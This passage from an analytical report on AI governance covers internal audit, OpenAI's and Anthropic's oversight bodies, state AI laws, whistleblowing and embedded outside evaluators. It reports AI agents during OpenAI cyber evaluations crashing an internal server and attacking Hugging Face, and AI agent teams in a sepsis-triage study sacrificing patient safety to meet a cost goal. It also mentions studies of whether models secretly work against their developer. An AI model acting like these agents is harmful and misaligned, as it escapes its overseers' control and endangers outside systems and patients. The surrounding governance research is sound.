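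Separate appraisal protects individuals in a similar way. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, called on banks to pay their risk staff independently of the business areas those staff oversee. In the worked example based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, independent pay sets the evaluator's reward for deployment at zero, so she puts all her effort into safety.

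Even if a safety employee is appraised separately, she may have other reasons to favour a launch. She may hope to join the product team, or own shares that will rise if the launch goes well. At a company about to go public, those shares could be worth far more than her bonus, so separate appraisal may not remove her main financial interest in the launch. Managers may also keep some influence over pay, as they did at Boeing.

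### Auditing the checks

Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that developers should adopt the three lines model, which is common in large companies. Under this model, the people who build a product manage its risks, a risk department advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check whether both are doing their jobs. The auditors report to the board instead of to senior managers.

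An auditor at the invented company would ask whether the six-week check could detect the dangers it is meant to catch, how often managers had shortened it, and whether anyone had tested the filter with new wording. These questions could help her find means–ends decoupling that everyone else would miss if the paperwork were complete. She wouldn't decide whether the new model is safe. Schuett also thought auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers.

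He acknowledged that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. That last condition is hard to meet in AI because there is no agreement yet on what a good safety test looks like. An auditor who can't judge the test may check only whether somebody signed the form. By contrast, the Navy's submarine auditors, who helped reveal slipping standards in the 1980s, had written requirements to audit against.

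### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated mission as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to block the change after OpenAI accepted conditions, several of which give a committee of the nonprofit's board unusual power.

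The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a contract that gives this Safety and Security Committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can order extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. According to Delaware News (2025), the corporation's directors must also consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues.

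The committee's chair can't sit on the corporation's board, but can attend all board meetings and receives the information directors regularly get. OpenAI has to give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but doesn't need his approval. It can't end the agreement without his consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about the agreement. A company can rewrite an ordinary safety framework much more easily.

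When regulators accepted the deal, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). There is now some evidence against this. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by a campaign that criticised the restructuring, cites court testimony from Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back.

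Kolter's quoted testimony is rare evidence of stop authority being used at an AI developer, but it doesn't name the models or give the reasons for the delays or their length. The lack of pushback doesn't show whether the committee overruled people who badly wanted to launch or asked for a short delay that they already expected.

Not For Private Gain's main worry is that the committee's members are part-time and have no publicly known dedicated staff. This should be easy to fix, because the agreement requires the corporation to provide, without charge, the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. On paper, that is a stronger claim on OpenAI's resources than Superalignment had. However, when the campaign wrote its report, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, so most of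 the people who could demand resources would also have been responsible for providing them.

The agreement required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, may meet that requirement. In September 2026 he announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee, and mentioned no other seat (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. A committee member who believes this is more likely to ask for a delay.

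He can do so only if he hears about a problem in time. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity by its agents to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. The campaign could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier incidents. If nobody had, the committee could not have used its power to intervene before the attack.

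### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic divides similar responsibilities between an executive and an outside trust. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to judge models with the chief executive, get enough resources for safety work, follow up reports of non-compliance and tell the board about serious breaches. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder has the authority to get reluctant departments to cooperate, but one who leads research has little independence because he has a professional and financial interest in the models he judges.

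The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are more independent because they hold no financial stake in the company. Their main power is to choose directors, and Anthropic designed the Trust to eventually choose a majority of the board. They can influence who runs the company over several years, but unlike OpenAI's committee, they have no general power to halt a particular model. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. This may be a sensible safeguard against trustees who behave badly, but it also lets shareholders remove the Trust's power if it becomes inconvenient.

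The Trust's effect is hard to observe because nobody outside the boardroom would know whether a director it chose voted more cautiously than another director would have.

### A safety lead for a team of AI agents

Researchers can test different safety arrangements on identical groups of AI agents, which they can't easily do with companies. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either a single agent or a team of agents to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

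The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety goal. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500, so meeting that goal would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents couldn't meet both goals, so they had to choose how much safety to give up.

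Teams of agents usually gave up more of the safety goal than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about one point.

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. In one version, the project manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety document and gave it to everyone. To find out why results differed, the researchers had another AI model read the agents' records and note whether anyone had tested the complete system, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. The table shows average gains over an ordinary team across the five models.

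| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained by testing, discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead seems to have worked mainly because somebody tested the whole system again and fixed the problems they found. The document raised the safety score modestly, probably by making each programmer a little more cautious, but it didn't change how often agents tested the system or discovered harm. Having both a lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement, since a lead alone gave uneven results with two of the models.

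Requiring reviewers to approve each programmer's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Making every programmer responsible for safety didn't either. Programmers on ordinary teams tended to stay within their own tasks when they noticed a problem elsewhere, which Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility.

A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, gave a similar ranking, but diffusion of responsibility explained the results less well. The experiments used only Anthropic models. More importantly, the agents had no careers, bonuses or colleagues to disappoint, and human safety leads can rarely rewrite whatever they like. The experiments suggest the hypothesis that, in human teams, a company gains more from giving one person responsibility and authority for a whole product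 than from a well-written policy. A large developer could test this by randomly assigning safety leads to some of its product teams.

Some evidence comes from a distant field, workplace diversity programmes. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied them at 708 American workplaces in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Workplaces that made a person or committee responsible for progress had broader gains in the diversity of their managers than those that relied on training or on appraising managers. Training also worked better where somebody was responsible. But employers chose their own programmes, and those that appointed somebody may have cared more about diversity to begin with.

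### Laws about promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that doesn't follow its published framework may therefore be breaking the law, so some of its voluntary promises become binding.

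Within six weeks, the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) quotes the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, who called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The law lets a developer choose its own plan and change it later, provided that it follows the current version and doesn't lie about it. California's Department of Justice said only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

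A company that faces penalties for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy Californian and European law. According to Not For Private Gain, it leaves out several commitments in the older Preparedness Framework, including the commitment to stop developing a model further if it reaches critical capabilities. The new framework also covers mainly released models, and covers internal use only "in some cases". OpenAI could reply that a company should be careful about what it promises under threat of a fine, and that the stricter Preparedness Framework still applies. But if the law penalises only breaches of the new framework, the commitments it leaves out are still non-binding safety goals.

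The penalty may also be too small. In the earlier example, a halt cost the hypothetical company $60 million, so managers who thought only about money would choose a $1 million fine over a halt, even if the fine were certain.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, in addition to fines, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. Taking away those profits is a penalty that grows with the money a company makes from the risk. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major developer had identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards since July.

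California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the state's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Bonta blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He is alleging goal displacement, but he is also bringing the case, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on the accusation. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose committee can halt releases, so the Foundation's directors now have another reason to ask what the company is testing.

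Other laws are too new to judge. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and creates duties similar to California's, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. If the auditors can examine whether a developer's checks work, they could find problems that a published framework would not reveal. But a developer with an undemanding plan will pass if the auditors only compare its actions with that plan.

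The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to regulating a company's internal structure. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to define who is responsible for serious risks at each level of the organisation. They also agree to give those people enough staff, money and computing power, and to make staff who assess risks independent enough to do so without bias. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The effect of these commitments will depend largely on what officials accept as "enough".

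### Protecting people who speak

SB 53 protects employees of large developers who work on catastrophic risks. Their employer can't punish them for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager who can deal with it, and must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. This could help someone like Dave, who feared becoming an unprotected whistleblower, but the law doesn't protect every conversation about safety.

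The three researchers OpenAI dismissed over its rules on sensitive information had worked closely with outside safety groups. One had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. Even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees if the company doesn't explain what its rules forbid.

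A law that protects formal reports may do little for an engineer who only wants to ask an outside expert whether a strange result matters. Barkett and colleagues suggest a system like American aviation's, in which pilots and others can report incidents anonymously and without assigning fault. That would give people a way to mention small problems before anyone has to become a whistleblower.

### Evaluators inside the company

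Outside evaluators have usually seen only what a developer chose to show them. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies had started by mid-November, but on very different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customer data and model design details. METR can publicly object to redactions it thinks are unjustified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR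 researchers employee-level access*.

NASA's outside advisers were hampered because they depended on managers for information, and these terms reduce that dependence. But METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic also chose METR itself, and the two organisations know each other well because METR helped Karnofsky develop the first safety frameworks. Although METR can embarrass Anthropic, it can't stop a launch.

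OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company. METR's initial study covers misbehaviour in one large training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

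OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This warns readers, but Apollo may find it hard to independently establish an employee's account of a rushed check.

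HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report, adds that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

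Mowshowitz welcomed the studies but pointed out that none of them examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Even skilled evaluators probably won't discover that managers shortened a check to meet a deadline if they study only a single training run, but they might if they could read messages and talk freely to staff. OpenAI's pilot therefore falls short of Altman's pledge so far, though OpenAI calls it a first phase and there is no sign that a launch date caused the shortfall.

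ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that the pilot's assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to use independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A short study on an agreed subject could plausibly satisfy it. SB 53 has penalties but doesn't require developers to let evaluators in, so the outside evaluation that would reveal most about displacement still depends on promises that nobody can enforce.

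### The objection from privacy law

The law professor Ari Waldman has argued that legal duties can create the appearance of protection without protecting people much. He found that technology companies responded to privacy law by appointing privacy officers, training staff and writing long assessments, but designed their products much as before. In Ahlawat and colleagues' summary of his explanation, companies limit how much privacy staff work with product teams and favour features that make money. Laws that emphasise procedures over results make this easier. Waldman concluded that many privacy professionals, whatever their intentions, end up serving their employers' interest in collecting data.

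Waldman drew on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's studies of American laws against discrimination at work. Employers responded to vague duties by creating policies and complaint procedures, and judges gradually began to treat these as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether the measures worked. If regulators did the same with AI, a developer could satisfy them with a framework, a risk report and an incident form, and the law would then encourage means–ends decoupling.

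Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed leading privacy officers in five countries and found that some, particularly in the United States and Germany, had real influence over their companies' decisions. Waldman also spoke to engineers, many of whom had little contact with privacy staff. Both accounts could be accurate, because an officer can build an impressive programme that doesn't reach the people writing the software. For AI, this suggests asking engineers what a safety rule made them change, as well as asking the safety team what the rule requires.

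A company's public safety documents can also have consequences it didn't intend. California's complaint accuses OpenAI of deceiving people about its safety practices, and the state could make that claim only because the company had described those practices publicly. Companies take legal arguments most seriously, so even a weak legal duty may help an evaluator who wants two more weeks for a test, if a lawyer agrees that skipping it would break the law.

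Neither reply shows that compliance makes products safer, and Waldman's criticism could also apply to embedded evaluators if companies control what those evaluators study. The criticism applies less to rules that someone can check by measuring a result. For example, an evaluator can attack a filter and count how often it fails, and a developer can't lower that count by writing a better report.

### Matching arrangements to forms of displacement

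| Form of displacement | Arrangements that address it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company drops the goal, openly or one recommendation at a time | Stop authority outside the launching managers' control, written answers to objections, and penalties for breaking published commitments | Limited. OpenAI's board committee formally requested two delays, and the Navy's submarine record is encouraging. Penalties for AI developers are almost untested |
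| Managers rank the goal below deployment | A burden of proof on those who want to launch, protected budgets and computing power, and separate appraisal | Moderate for the problem, but limited for the remedies. Bank studies link stronger risk functions to lower risk, though careful banks may also choose them |
| A procedure replaces the goal | Internal audit of whether checks work, a safety lead responsible for the whole product, and evaluators who choose what to examine | Suggestive. A lead restored testing and repair in teams of AI agents, and Navy audits helped to find slipping standards |
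| People redefine the goal until they have met it | Advance notice of changes to a regulator, and outside evaluators who can publish without permission | Weak. Outsiders have caught unannounced changes to published policies, but embedded evaluators have only just started |
| Standards drift while warnings fail to reach decision-makers | Anonymous incident reports, whistleblower protection, and a board committee with its own staff and access to information | Mostly accident inquiries, which show how warnings got lost but rarely test a remedy |
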